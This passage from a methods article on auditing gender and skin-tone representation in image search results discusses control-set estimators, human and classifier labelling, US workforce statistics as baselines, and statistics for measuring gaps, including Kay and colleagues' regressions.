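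Keswani and Celis then tried choosing the control set by picking the labelled pictures that best separate the two groups while avoiding near-duplicates. This widened the gap to 0.96 for gender and 0.34 for skin tone, and the estimates varied much less. However, their average no longer matched the true value, because the chosen pictures weren't typical of their groups. This method also requires more labels, because someone has to label all 200 candidates to find the best 50. Keswani and Celis warn that such a set might contain only people who look typically male or female and leave out transgender people, so they recommend reviewing it by hand.

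DivScore assumes that the women in the control set look like the women in the collection, and likewise for the men. This is reasonable for portraits of politicians, who pose in much the same way. The celebrity photos in the second image test were also similar to one another, and the carefully chosen control set gave estimates close to the truth for most of the 29 features, such as glasses. Neither test used search results for jobs.

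Job searches could easily break the assumption. VGG16 learned to recognise objects, so its features reflect helmets, scrubs and desks as well as faces. If every picture on a page shows a hard hat, and a few men but no women in the control set wear one, the page will look more similar to the men, whatever the gender of the people pictured. If this adds 0.02 to the similarity to men, the estimated share of women falls by about three percentage points when the gap between the baselines is 0.35. With a gap of 0.08, as for skin tone, the same increase changes the estimate by 12.5 percentage points.

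A difference between the control set and the results page does little harm if it affects the control set's men and women equally. If the control set contains only indoor portraits and the page shows people outdoors, the page will be less similar to both groups, and the subtraction in the last step removes most of the effect. The estimate is skewed when the clothes and settings on the page resemble one gender's control pictures more than the other's, as they often will in occupational photos. An auditor could use a control set that pairs men and women in the same jobs and clothes, or crop the pictures to faces first.

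### Labelling a random sample instead

Labelling a random sample is simpler and needs no assumption about what the pictures look like. A sample of 50 pictures from a large collection that is half women will usually give an estimate within 14 percentage points of the truth, and a sample of 1,000 within about three. In Keswani and Celis's own tests on skin tone, estimates from random samples of 50 varied less than DivScore's.

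They argue that random samples are too expensive when there are many collections, because each one needs new labels, while a single control set can serve them all. With 50 labels per sample, 96 job searches would need 4,800 labels instead of 50. But occupational audits are small, so this saves little money. At the 50 cents per 50 images that Feng and Shah paid, three labels for every image on a page of 100 cost $3, and all 105 of Pew's searches would have cost about $315. An auditor should probably label every image. People also notice things that a similarity score would miss, such as the sexualised pictures that Kay and colleagues found for "construction worker".

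DivScore makes more sense for thousands of searches or for results that change every day. Keswani and Celis suggest a browser plugin that estimates the balance of Google's image results as a person searches.

An auditor can also combine a classifier with a random sample, using a method called prediction-powered inference. The classifier labels everything, people label a random sample from the same collection, and the auditor adds the average difference between the two on that sample:

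$$\text{estimate} = \text{classifier's share, all faces} + (\text{human share} - \text{classifier's share, sampled faces})$$

If the classifier finds 40% women overall, but 36% in a sample where human labellers find 38%, the corrected estimate is 42%. Unlike the Rogan-Gladen correction, this prediction-powered method doesn't need separate error rates for men and women. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports that estimates of those rates can vary a lot when the labelled sample is small, and that prediction-powered methods are more stable. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), uncorrected confidence intervals, which treated the model's predictions as true, missed the real value.

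The gain from using a classifier depends on its error rates. With Pew's error rates, 500 human labels would give about the same precision as 950 without the classifier, provided the whole collection is much larger than the sample. With a model that has a 3.6% error rate, 500 labels would give the same precision as more than 3,000 without it.

### Multimodal models as labellers

Multimodal AI models can label pictures without special training. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (Contreras, 2025) describes an automated scoring system, built on such a model, that judged 965 AI-generated pictures of people at work. One human rater checked 140 of them and agreed with the system on 135, or 96.4%, with a kappa of 0.92. With only 140 pictures checked, the true rate of agreement could be from about 92% to 98%.

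Contreras works for the company that sells the scoring system, and the test was easier than an audit of search results. Each prompt asked for one person doing a job, so the images had few of the crowds and blurry backgrounds that caused trouble for Pew's classifier. The system also labelled people only as "a man" or "not a man". A figure with a hidden face could count as "not a man", so subtracting the men doesn't reliably give the share of women.

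Most of the disagreements involved unclear pictures, such as those of people with hidden faces, and there the human rater was more willing to guess gender than the system was. Auditors who want to avoid guesses based on stereotypes might prefer the system's answers on such pictures. But *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) found that multimodal models agree strongly with each other about gender and sometimes supply a gender that human annotators left out. The annotators may have overlooked it, or the models may have guessed. The models' agreement doesn't show which, because models trained on similar pictures may share the same stereotypes.

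Testing a classifier requires images with known labels. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) avoids the need for annotators by prompting an image generator for groups such as "three Black women" and keeping only images with the right number of faces. This produced 1,832 faces, which were used to check three classifiers. The method takes little work and can reveal large errors, but the labels are right only if the generator followed the prompt, and generated faces are probably clearer than a welder's face in a photo from a building site.

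For search results, people need to label some of the actual results, and the way an auditor selects them affects the error rates. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* checked its classifier on 648 images, selected to cover each gender and race that the classifier had predicted, with two human annotators. Selecting by prediction ensures that rare groups appear in the sample, but the auditor then has to weight the results. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of faces as women, and people check 100 faces it labelled as women and 100 it labelled as men. They find 80 women in the first group and two in the second. It looks as if the classifier finds 80 of 82 women, or 98%. But faces labelled as men are nine times as common in the search results, so the two missed women stand for many more:

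$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.80}{0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.90 \times 0.02} = 0.82$$

The classifier actually labels about 82% of the women correctly. An auditor who used 98% as the sensitivity in the Rogan-Gladen correction would report too few women, and the error would be largest in jobs where most of the people pictured are women.

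## Workforce statistics as the reference

An auditor who has a reliable share of women in the images still needs a figure to compare it with. Most US audits take it from a table that the BLS publishes every year. The table lists several hundred occupations, with the number of people in each and the percentages who are women, White, Black, Asian and Hispanic. These are some of the 2025 figures, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment status of the civilian noninstitutional population, 1955 to date* and the tables that accompany it:

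| Occupation | Workers | Women | Black | Asian | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 163.5 million | 47.1% | 12.7% | 7.5% | 20.0% |
| Chief executives | 1.8 million | 33.0% | 5.6% | 7.0% | 8.4% |
| Registered nurses | 3.5 million | 87.3% | 16.0% | 10.6% | 10.0% |
| Software developers | 2.3 million | 20.3% | 5.4% | 39.8% | 6.1% |
| Construction labourers | 2.4 million | 4.7% | 7.3% | 2.0% | 55.2% |
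| Nursing assistants | 1.4 million | 86.9% | 39.3% | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| Surgeons | 73,000 | 25.9% | 6.2% | 20.4% | 1.3% |

Women's share of chief executives was 27% in 2012, the year Kay and colleagues used, so the reference has changed by six points since the first audit. The BLS reports percentages to one decimal place, but they are survey estimates and can be wrong by ten points or more for small occupations.

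### Who answers the survey

The figures come from the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households. According to *Current Population Survey*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, Census Bureau interviewers try to reach "a responsible person" in each household. At the first interview they list everyone who lives there, with details such as date of birth, race and Hispanic origin. Each month they ask about every member's work during one particular week. According to the National Center for Education Statistics, a US government agency, one adult answers for the whole household.

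In workforce statistics, a worker's recorded occupation and race may come from someone they live with, such as a husband or flatmate. People seldom misreport the sex of somebody they live with, but they are more likely to describe that person's job vaguely, which can put the worker in the wrong occupational category.

Misrecorded occupations affect the workforce reference much as classifier errors affect the image results. Suppose women are 30% of real chief executives, but one in ten people recorded as a chief executive actually does another job, in which 60% of workers are women. The table would then show women at 33% of chief executives. Such errors make very unbalanced occupations look more balanced than they are, but the published table doesn't show by how much.

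The survey also covers only civilians, so an auditor who searches for "soldier" has no BLS figure to compare the results with.

### Small occupations

Sampling error is the difference between an estimate from a sample and the value for the whole population. The *DW Source and Accuracy Statement 2012* distinguishes it from nonsampling error, which includes mistakes by interviewers and respondents. Interviewing more households reduces only sampling error.

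The BLS doesn't print margins of error in the occupation table, but a rough calculation is possible. If the 60,000 households contain 1.2 workers each, the monthly sample has 72,000 workers, and each stands for about 2,270 of the country's 163.5 million. An occupation with 50,000 workers would then have about 22 people in the sample. Households take part for four months, drop out for eight and return for four, so over a year the survey reaches a little over three times as many different people, or about 75 in that occupation. If half of them are women, the 95% margin of error is:

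$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{75}} \approx 0.11$$

The margin is 11 percentage points in either direction. For chief executives, the same method gives about 2,700 people and a margin of just under two points, which is small next to the gaps that audits have reported for "CEO". The real margins are somewhat wider, because some households don't respond and because the survey picks households in stages rather than one by one from the whole country.

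The 2022 edition of the table, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic or Latino ethnicity*, shows how much the small occupations can move in three years:

| Occupation | Workers in 2025 | Women, 2022 | Women, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers and driver/sales workers | 3.6 million | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Stockers and order fillers | 1.7 million | 37.5% | 35.7% |
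| Printing press operators | 142,000 | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Dental laboratory and similar technicians | 75,000 | 43.3% | 61.3% |
| Helpers of production workers | 68,000 | 31.0% | 49.5% |

The last three rows show some of the largest changes, and other small occupations barely changed. Still, dental laboratories probably did not replace so many men with women in three years. If 50% of the people in the images for "dental technician" were women, an auditor would report about seven points too many women using the 2022 figure and 11 too few using the 2025 one.

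Shares by race are at least as unstable. Asian workers were 18.0% of tailors, dressmakers and sewers in 2022 and 5.8% in 2025.

Averaging three or four years of data would make the reference more stable for small occupations, but somewhat slower to reflect real change. The 2025 figures average only 11 months because the federal government shutdown stopped the October survey, and the BLS warns that they are not strictly comparable with other years.

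In 2025 the 50,000-worker minimum for published percentages excluded actors, economists, optometrists and telemarketers, so nobody can repeat Kay and colleagues' comparison for telemarketers with that year's table. The category that Lam and colleagues split into "models" and "demonstrators" also has no published percentage for 2025. Cabinetmakers had one in 2022 (10.3% women), but lost it when their estimated number fell from 71,000 to 42,000. An annual audit will lose and regain occupations in this way, even if the search results stay the same.

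### One job title, several categories

Sampling error matters little for large occupations, but choosing the wrong category can move the reference for those by 50 points.

Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, compared pictures from four versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion with BLS figures for 20 jobs, including "cleaner". The BLS splits cleaners into two categories. In the figures that Gupta and Brown used, women were about 29% of janitors and building cleaners and about 89% of maids and housekeeping cleaners. The paper used a weighted average of 46% and warned readers to treat it with caution.

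An average of 46% implies about two and a half janitors for every maid. The 2025 table has 2.34 million janitors and 1.39 million maids, a ratio of 1.7 to one, which gives 55%. Gupta and Brown used 2023 figures, so some of the difference could be real change. The table below shows how an auditor would judge a results page for "cleaner" with 50% women under each plausible choice:

| Reference for "cleaner" (2025) | Women in the job | Gap for a page with 50% women |
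|---|---|---|
| Janitors and building cleaners | 36.2% | 14 points too many |
| All building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 41.3% | 9 points too many |
| Janitors and maids together | 54.9% | 5 points too few |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 86.4% | 36 points too few |

Gupta and Brown's finding still holds despite this problem, because the generators showed women in only 8% to 20% of the pictures of cleaners, below even the 29% share of women among janitors. But the size of the shortfall depends on the category, and is 9 to 21 percentage points against janitors and 26 to 38 against the average.

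The category also decides which pictures count as anti-stereotypical. For cleaners, these are pictures of women if the reference is janitors and pictures of men if it is maids. Gupta and Brown listed "cleaner" among ten historically female jobs, although their figure of 46% women makes men the majority. They report that 57.6% of the images for those ten jobs showed men. Cleaners, at 80% to 92% men depending on the model, raised that figure slightly, as the other nine jobs average 54% or 55%.

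"Teacher" has the same problem in a milder form. In 2025 women were 52.3% of postsecondary teachers, 56.5% of secondary school teachers, 79.2% of elementary and middle school teachers and 97.1% of preschool and kindergarten teachers. A results page with 70% women shows too many women if the reference is secondary school teachers and too few if it is elementary and middle school teachers.

A broad category can also include people the search term does not bring to mind. Gupta and Brown matched "scientist" to the BLS group for life, physical and social science occupations, which was 48% women in their figures and 49.4% in 2025. About a third of the group are technicians, research assistants, and health and safety specialists. Among the scientists, women's share in 2025 ranged from 31.1% for chemists and materials scientists to 71.3% for the main category of psychologists.

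Even for "chief executive", which has its own category, the reference figure depends on whom that category includes. The BLS counts 1.8 million chief executives, about 3,600 for each Fortune 500 company, so almost all of them run businesses and organisations that few searchers have heard of.

An auditor could choose the reference by looking at what the pictures show. If 70 of 100 pictures for "cleaner" show office or school cleaning and 30 show hotel or home cleaning, weighting the two categories accordingly gives a reference of 51%. But annotators may let a person's gender affect how they sort unclear pictures, the problem that led Kay and colleagues to drop "hairdresser". They may label a woman with a mop as a housekeeper and a man with a mop as a janitor. The reference would then follow the gender of the people pictured and hide part of any gap. To avoid this, annotators would have to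 judge the setting with the people blurred out.

A simpler safeguard is to list every plausible category before running the search and report the gap for each. If the gap is positive for some categories and negative for others, as in the table above, the audit can't show whether women are over- or underrepresented in that job.

### Whose workforce

BLS figures describe workers in the United States, but images in US search results come from websites and photo agencies around the world. Researchers who audited image generators in 2025 collectively used US, global and Finnish workforce figures.

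The choice of country matters most for jobs in which the share of women varies between countries. Women were 41.7% of US physicians in 2025, excluding surgeons, radiologists and emergency doctors, whom the BLS lists separately. In Finland, most doctors are women. A page of image results for "doctor" with 50% women would therefore show too many women by the US figure and too few by the Finnish one.

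It makes more sense to use workforce statistics from the searcher's country than from the countries where the pictures were taken. An auditor usually can't tell where a stock photo was taken, and knowing wouldn't help much when the doctor in it is a model. If pictures shape what people believe about the jobs open to them, the jobs that matter are mostly in their own country. US figures are therefore the natural choice for a search run from Boston. The choice is harder for image generators, which may return the same kind of picture to users in every country.

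Global figures don't describe any actual job market, and the most populous countries dominate them, so they are less neutral than they seem. They also make it harder to match job titles to categories, because countries define occupations differently and anyone combining their statistics has to use broad groups. In the US table, for example, matching "doctor" to the whole group of healthcare practitioners and technical workers, which includes nurses, would make the reference 75.3% women instead of 41.7%.

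### Race and Hispanic origin

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) records race and Hispanic origin separately, so Hispanic people can be of any race. In 2011 the survey counted 93% of them as White, 3% as Black and 1% as Asian (BLS, *Occupational employment by race and ethnicity, 2011*, 2012). The White share of an occupation therefore includes most of its Hispanic workers.

Comparing classifier labels with the BLS figures can reverse a finding, because classifiers often treat "Latino" as an alternative to "White". Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, free software that assigns each face to one of six groups, including White and Latino Hispanic. It labelled 49.5% of the generated construction workers as White. They didn't compare this with the workforce, but since 86.4% of construction labourers were White in 2025, anyone who did would report that White workers were underrepresented by about 37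 percentage points.

However, 55.2% of construction labourers were Hispanic. The White and Hispanic shares add up to 141.6%, so at least 41.6% of the workers must be both. At most 44.8% were therefore White and not Hispanic, a group much closer to the software's "White" category. Compared with that share, the pictures overrepresent White workers by at least about five percentage points.

Black shares are much less sensitive to this because so few Hispanic people are recorded as Black. The Black share of workers in an occupation is therefore the most convenient BLS column to compare with skin tone, but it has a different problem.

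### Black workers as a stand-in for dark skin

Celis and Keswani had no official figures on skin tone, so they plotted their skin tone results against the share of Black workers in each job. Because race doesn't determine skin tone, measuring a gap from such a plot can lead to the opposite of the correct conclusion.

Suppose a workforce of 100 people includes 12 Black workers, and annotators would label nine of them and eight of the other 88 workers as dark-skinned. The workforce is then 17% dark-skinned. If 16% of the people in the search results have dark skin, dark-skinned people look overrepresented because that figure is four points above the Black share of the workforce, but it is one point below the dark-skinned share.

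To see how this varies between jobs, let *B* be the Black share of a job, *s* the fraction of Black workers whom annotators would label as dark-skinned and *t* the same fraction for everyone else. The dark-skinned share *D* is:

$$D = sB + t(1-B)$$

The formula has the same form as the one for classifier errors, with race in place of gender. In the example, *s* is 0.75 and *t* is 8/88, or 0.09. If those two rates held in every job, the 2025 BLS figures would give:

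| Occupation | Black workers | Dark-skinned workers |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| All occupations | 12.7% | 17.5% |
| Security guards and gambling surveillance officers | 36.0% | 32.8% |
| Nursing assistants | 39.3% | 35.0% |

With these rates, the Black share is too low a reference for any job in which fewer than about 27% of workers are Black, and too high for the rest. Suppose 10% of the people in images for "CEO" have dark skin and 37% of those for "nursing assistant" do. Measured against the Black share of workers, dark-skinned people would appear overrepresented among the chief executives and underrepresented among the nursing assistants, when the opposite would be true in both cases.

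The same thing happens on a plot of all the jobs together. If every page of images matched its workforce perfectly, the points would lie on a line that starts at 9% for a job with no Black workers and rises by only two thirds of a percentage point for each extra point of Black workers. Someone who expected them to lie on the diagonal, where the two shares are equal, would wrongly conclude that search results smooth out racial differences between jobs.

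The cutoff between light and dark skin affects the dark-skinned share of images but not the Black share of the workforce. Among Celis and Keswani's images with a majority skin type, moving the cutoff by one type gives a dark-skinned share of either 28% or 10%. The Black share of the US workforce is 12.7%, so the dark-skinned share of images could be 15 points above it or three points below it.

The plot can still show whether the two shares rise together, but a typical page has perhaps ten dark-skinned faces, so individual occupations will scatter widely around any fitted line.

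### Other baselines

Metaxa and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring race in both the images and the workforce statistics, though viewers can misread race and a relative may have reported it for the official record. Misreading alone could explain the six-point shortage of people of colour they found only if viewers took more than a quarter of the people of colour in the images for White and never made the opposite mistake. Such a comparison can therefore support a gap in percentage points, as long as the image labels and the statistics treat Hispanic people the same way. It doesn't measure skin tone within a race, so a page of results could match the Black share of a job exactly and show only lighter-skinned Black people.

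Gleason and colleagues used the Monk scale's midpoint, 5.5, as a baseline, but a population's average tone need not be 5.5, and a mostly White workforce's will not be. Suppose three quarters of the workers in a country have an average tone of 2.5 and the rest an average of 6, which makes the workforce average 3.4. The Google results, at 3.19, would be 2.3 steps lighter than the midpoint but only 0.2 steps lighter than the workers. That 0.2-step difference is smaller than the shift that Gleason and colleagues got by reweighting their annotators.

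The midpoint also depends on how the designer of a scale spaced the steps. A scale with more steps for light skin would have a lighter middle step, so the same page of results could fall below the midpoint of one scale and above the midpoint of another.

Comparing results with the midpoint of the scale can show, for example, that most people in them are in the lighter half. It can't show underrepresentation relative to any group of real people. The midpoint would be a reasonable target for someone who thinks results should show all tones equally, but choosing it is a value judgment. Comparisons between search engines, or between two kinds of search, need no baseline as long as the same annotators label both.

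The best reference would be a survey that records both skin tone and occupation. In 2012, interviewers for the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US adults, rated respondents' skin tone on a ten-step card. But the survey had only about 2,000 respondents. If 1,200 of them had jobs, and chief executives were as common among them as in the BLS table, the sample would contain about 13 chief executives. A survey of this size can describe the skin tones of American workers as a whole, but not those of workers in any one occupation.

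An auditor could combine the two sources. The skin tone survey would supply the fraction of each racial group with dark skin, and the BLS table would supply the racial mix of each job. For illustration, suppose interviewers rate 75% of Black workers, 20% of Asian workers and 6% of everyone else as dark-skinned:

| Occupation | Black | Asian | Estimated dark-skinned share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 5.6% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
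| Software developers | 5.4% | 39.8% | 15.3% |
| All occupations | 12.7% | 7.5% | 15.8% |

Chief executives and software developers have nearly the same share of Black workers, so they would appear almost side by side on Celis and Keswani's plot. But their combined estimates differ by 4.5 points because so many software developers are Asian.

The estimate assumes that people of the same race have the same range of skin tones in every job, which is doubtful. If employers favour lighter-skinned applicants, Black chief executives will have lighter skin on average than Black workers in general, and the reference will overstate the share of dark-skinned chief executives. The "Asian" column combines people of Indian and Chinese descent, whose proportions surely differ between software and nail salons. The interviewers saw respondents in person, while annotators see photos whose lighting they can't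 control, so both groups would need to use the same scale, and some people should be rated both in person and from photos. With these problems addressed, the reference could probably support a claim that results are ten points short of dark-skinned people in some job, but not a claim about a two-point gap.

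## Calculating the gap between results and workforce

Auditors mostly use five statistics to compare women's share of the images with their share of the workforce across dozens of jobs: the difference in percentage points, the ratio, the number of jobs where the image share is above or below the workforce share, the share of anti-stereotypical images, and a regression across jobs. These statistics can lead to conflicting conclusions about the same search results.

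### Differences, ratios and odds

In 2013, women made up 11% of the people in image results for "CEO" and 27% of people in the job, a difference of 16 points whether calculated for women or men. The ratio for women is 0.41, so they appear at about two fifths of their real rate. The ratio for men is 89/73, or 1.22, which makes the same results look much less skewed.

Subtracting women's share of the workforce from their share of the results can understate the gap in occupations with few women. If 4% of workers are women, a results page that shows none falls only four percentage points short. The ratio of the two shares would be zero, which describes that page better. But ratios are unstable for such occupations, because one more woman among 100 images raises the ratio by 0.25, compared with 0.02 in an occupation where half the workers are women.

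The odds ratio avoids some of these problems. The odds are the number of women per man. For "CEO", they are 11/89 in the images and 27/73 among actual CEOs, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 0.33. The odds ratio for men is the inverse, 3.0, so the size of the skew is the same whichever gender is measured. But the odds ratio is harder to explain to a general reader.

Suppose an audit covers three jobs, in which women are 10%, 50% and 90% of workers, and the results show 5%, 44% and 90% women:

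| | 10% women | 50% women | 90% women | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women in the images | 5% | 44% | 90% | |
| Difference | −5 points | −6 points | 0 | −3.7 on average |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.79 on average |
| Odds ratio | 0.47 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.72 (geometric mean) |
| Above or below | Below | Below | Equal | 2 of 3 below |
| Anti-stereotypical share | 5% | 44% or 56% | 10% | 20% or 24% |

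The job with 50% women has the largest gap in percentage points, but the job with 10% women has the largest gap by ratio or odds ratio. The average difference of 3.7 percentage points doesn't describe any of the three jobs.

The average gap also depends on how the auditor assigns plus and minus signs. For four jobs, Singh and colleagues subtracted the BLS share of women from the share in the images. Wikipedia's images averaged 24.1 points below the BLS share. When the researchers rescored the same images, counting any departure from the BLS figures toward an even split as positive, Wikipedia's score became +12.2.

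Most of that credit came from librarians. Women are 79% of librarians but 24.5% of those in the Wikipedia images, so Wikipedia got 54.5 points for challenging the stereotype. But 24.5% is nearly as far from 50% as 79% is. If the credit were instead how many points closer to 50% the images are than the workforce, the credit for librarians would be 3.5 points and Wikipedia's average would be −0.5. The New York Times, which scored best, would drop only from 20.9 to 18.6.

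### Counting jobs above and below

Lam and colleagues counted women as underrepresented in 57% of jobs and overrepresented in 42%, however small the difference. Only "pharmacist" matched the reference exactly, and 16% of the 105 jobs were within five percentage points of it.

Counts like these are weaker evidence of an overall tendency than they seem. If Google's results had no such tendency, each page would be about equally likely to land above or below the reference, and the 104 jobs that didn't match would split at least as unevenly as 60 to 44 about one time in seven.

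The sizes of the gaps are more informative than a count of jobs with a shortfall, which gives the roughly 50-point shortfall of women in images of bill collectors the same weight as a one-point shortfall. In the ten jobs with the largest shortfalls, women's share of the images averaged 33 points below their share of the workforce, compared with 12 points in the other 50 jobs with a shortfall. Those ten jobs, a sixth of those with a shortfall, account for more than a third of the total gap.

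Counting the jobs that one gender dominates has a similar weakness, because a page with 80% men is counted and one with 79% is not.

### The share of anti-stereotypical images

For each job, Celis and Keswani calculated the share of images showing whichever gender was the minority in the BLS figures. They counted women in the 52 of 96 jobs where men were the majority, and men in the other 44. The minority gender's share averaged 30% in the top 50 Google results, with a standard deviation of 22 points.

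They argue that the minority gender's average share measures stereotype exaggeration better than the share of women does. They are right that the share of women can miss exaggeration completely. Suppose women are 20% of one job and 80% of another, and the images show 10% and 90%. The average share of women is 50% in both the images and the workforce, but the minority gender's average share falls from 20% in the workforce to 10% in the images.

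However, the statistic uses the workforce figures only to decide which gender to count. For a job with 5% women, an accurate page of results scores 5%, while a page showing 30% women scores 30%. Whether Celis and Keswani's average of 30% is low therefore depends on what accurate results would score. In the BLS figures that Gupta and Brown list for their 20 jobs, the minority gender averages 19% of workers, so accurate results for those jobs would average 19%, and results averaging 30% would be more balanced than the jobs. The 96 jobs may be less segregated than these 20, but the 30% average alone doesn't show that Google exaggerates stereotypes.

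Subtracting the minority gender's share of the workforce from its share of the images fixes this. In the example with two jobs, the result is −10 points for each, which measures the exaggeration. The unadjusted share still makes sense for Celis and Keswani's goal of producing balanced results, whatever the workforce looks like.

The statistic also becomes unreliable for jobs where women make up about half the workforce. Gupta and Brown's reference for "scientist" is 48% women, and the image generators they tested showed women in 1% to 18% of the pictures. That range is the anti-stereotypical share, because women are the minority. If the reference rose to 51%, men would be the minority and the share for the same pictures would be 82% to 99%, although the difference between the pictures and the reference would grow by only three percentage points. The reference could easily pass 50%, since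 the BLS figure for that group had reached 49.4% by 2025.

In the worked example, the job with 50% women has no minority gender. Under Celis and Keswani's rule, a tie counts as a female job, so the 56% of images showing men would count as anti-stereotypical. The three jobs would then average 24%, above the 23% that accurate results would score, even though the images underrepresent women in two of the jobs and men in none.

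Moving the cutoff between male and female jobs doesn't help much. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* counts a picture as matching the stereotype if it shows the job's majority gender, but it also compares jobs with 47.1%, women's share of all US workers. Women make up 49.4% of scientists, so the job is male by the first standard and female by the second.

*The Digital Mirror* (2025), an audit of image generators, sorts jobs into five bands by women's share of the Finnish workforce, from under 10% to over 90%, with a balanced band in the middle. DALL·E 3 showed women in 3.2% of its pictures of jobs in the balanced band. A job that moves from 49% to 51% women stays in that band. But the three middle bands together span 80 points, so the share of women on a page of results can be 20 points off their share of the workforce and still fall into the right band.

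### Kay's two regressions

Kay and colleagues wanted to separate stereotype exaggeration from a general shortage of women across all jobs, since a simple average mixes the two. They fitted two models to their 45 jobs, both predicting the log-odds of women in the images.

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the odds. It is 0 for a share of 50%, −2.2 for 10% and +2.2 for 90%. Any predicted log-odds converts back to a share between 0% and 100%.

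Let *p* be the share of women in the job and *q* the share in the images. The "stereotyped" model uses the plain workforce share:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,(p - 0.5)$$

The "non-stereotyped" model uses its log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In both models, *a* is the log-odds that a person in the images is a woman, for a job whose workforce is 50% women. If results matched the workforce, a plot of *q* against *p* would be a straight diagonal line. The non-stereotyped model gives that line when *a* is 0 and *b* is 1. The stereotyped model always gives an S-curve. When *b* is greater than 4, the curve is steeper than the diagonal in the middle, so jobs with a moderate majority of one gender have a larger majority in the images.

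Kay and colleagues concluded from plots of the errors that the stereotyped model fitted better. They also used Vuong's test, which compares two models that aren't special cases of each other. For each job, the test calculates how much more probable the observed result is under one model than under the other. It then averages these values and divides the average by its standard error. The result was z = 1.55, with p = 0.06.

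That p-value matches a one-sided test, which checks only whether the stereotyped model is better. A two-sided test, which checks whether either model is better, would give about 0.12. Kay and colleagues claim only "some evidence" of exaggeration, and that evidence comes from 45 jobs and a p-value above the usual 0.05 threshold.

There is also a problem with what the test compares. Kay and colleagues write that only the stereotyped model can account for results being more extreme than the workforce. That is true if the other model's slope is fixed at 1, but a regression normally estimates the slope, and a slope above 1 also gives an S-curve. Fitting both models to the three jobs in the worked example shows this. The stereotyped model has a slope of 6.4 and the non-stereotyped model a slope of 1.17, and they predict these shares of women in the images:

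| Women in the job | Stereotyped model | Non-stereotyped model |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 25% | 12.6% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| 75% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
| 90% | 90.4% | 90.4% |

Both models fit the three jobs equally well, and both predict too few women in a job with 25% women. For a job with 1% women, only the stereotyped model predicts too many. Vuong's test therefore compares the shapes of two curves, and a better fit for one doesn't by itself show exaggeration. A more direct test would check whether the slope of the non-stereotyped model is greater than 1. The paper doesn't report the slopes, but Kay's team put the data and code online, so anyone could run this test.

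For image generators, Contreras calculated the gap separately for stereotypically male and stereotypically female jobs, a simpler method that doesn't depend on the shape of a curve. In the male jobs, the share of men in the pictures was 11.9 percentage points higher than in the US workforce and 8.5 points higher than in the global one. In the female jobs, it was 2.9 points lower than in the global workforce, a gap too small to distinguish from zero given how much the jobs varied.

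### The shortage of women in evenly split jobs

Kay's second finding is stronger. In the stereotyped model, *a* was −0.26, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.07. Undoing the logarithm gives an odds ratio of:

$$e^{-0.26} = 0.77$$

So a job with equal numbers of men and women would have 0.77 women per man in its images. The share of women is:

$$\frac{0.77}{1 + 0.77} = 0.435$$

For a job with 50% women, the estimated share of women in the image results is 43.5%, with an interval of 38.9% to 48.2%. Kay and colleagues round this to "about 45%", which slightly understates the shortfall, since it is 6.5 points rather than five. They got similar results from the non-stereotyped model, so this finding doesn't depend on which model is right. *An Image of Society* later reported 42% for a job with 50% women, which is inside Kay's interval.

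Exaggeration and the general shortage of women combine differently in male and female jobs. The table below uses Kay's value of −0.26 and an invented slope of 5.5 to show the pattern:

| Women in the job | With exaggeration only | With both effects |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1% | 12.9% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 43.5% |
| 80% | 83.9% | 80.1% |

In the job with 20% women, exaggeration and the general shortage of women both lower the share of women in the images, by a total of seven percentage points. In the job with 80% women, exaggeration raises the share by about four points and the general shortage lowers it by about four, so the search results look accurate. The worked example has the same pattern, with too few women in the first two jobs and the right number in the third.

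The data can't show that exaggerating stereotypes and showing too few women are two separate effects. Images that did both would produce nearly the same curve as images that showed too few women except in female-dominated jobs. The second description is simpler, and it would be the better one if, for example, photographers used men by default unless a job was strongly associated with women.

*Online images amplify gender bias* compared averages across 685 occupations instead of fitting a curve. On its scale, −1 means all women and 1 means all men. The workforce averaged 0.08 and the Google images 0.15. Since the scale is two units long, the difference of 0.07 equals 3.5 percentage points, from 54% men to 57.5%. This is consistent with Kay's larger figure of 6.5 points, which is for evenly split jobs, because the shortage of women in images is smaller for jobs held mostly by women. The gaps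 in the three rows of the table above average 4.5 points.

### How certain is one job's share?

Researchers often report a margin of error for the share of a group, such as women, in the image results for a single job. If half of 100 images show women, the formula for survey estimates gives a margin of plus or minus 9.8 percentage points.

Gupta and Brown report this margin for each job and model. They treat the 16 of their 80 results that fall within 9.8 points of 50% as too close to call. This is reasonable for an image generator, which makes each picture by a partly random process and could make thousands more. The margin indicates how far the share might move if the generator made those extra pictures.

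The first 100 images a search engine returns for "CEO" are the ones it ranked highest, not a random sample. If 11 of them show women, that is a complete count of what the page showed, and the only errors come from the labels. The usual margin of error, about six points for a share of 11%, would apply if the engine had drawn the 100 images at random from a huge pool and the auditor wanted to know the share of women in that pool. Few people ask that question, and top-ranked images would be a poor way to answer it because they may differ from the rest.

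Most readers of an audit want to know whether they would get the same results if they ran the search themselves. Auditors have to repeat the search to find out.

### Repeating the search

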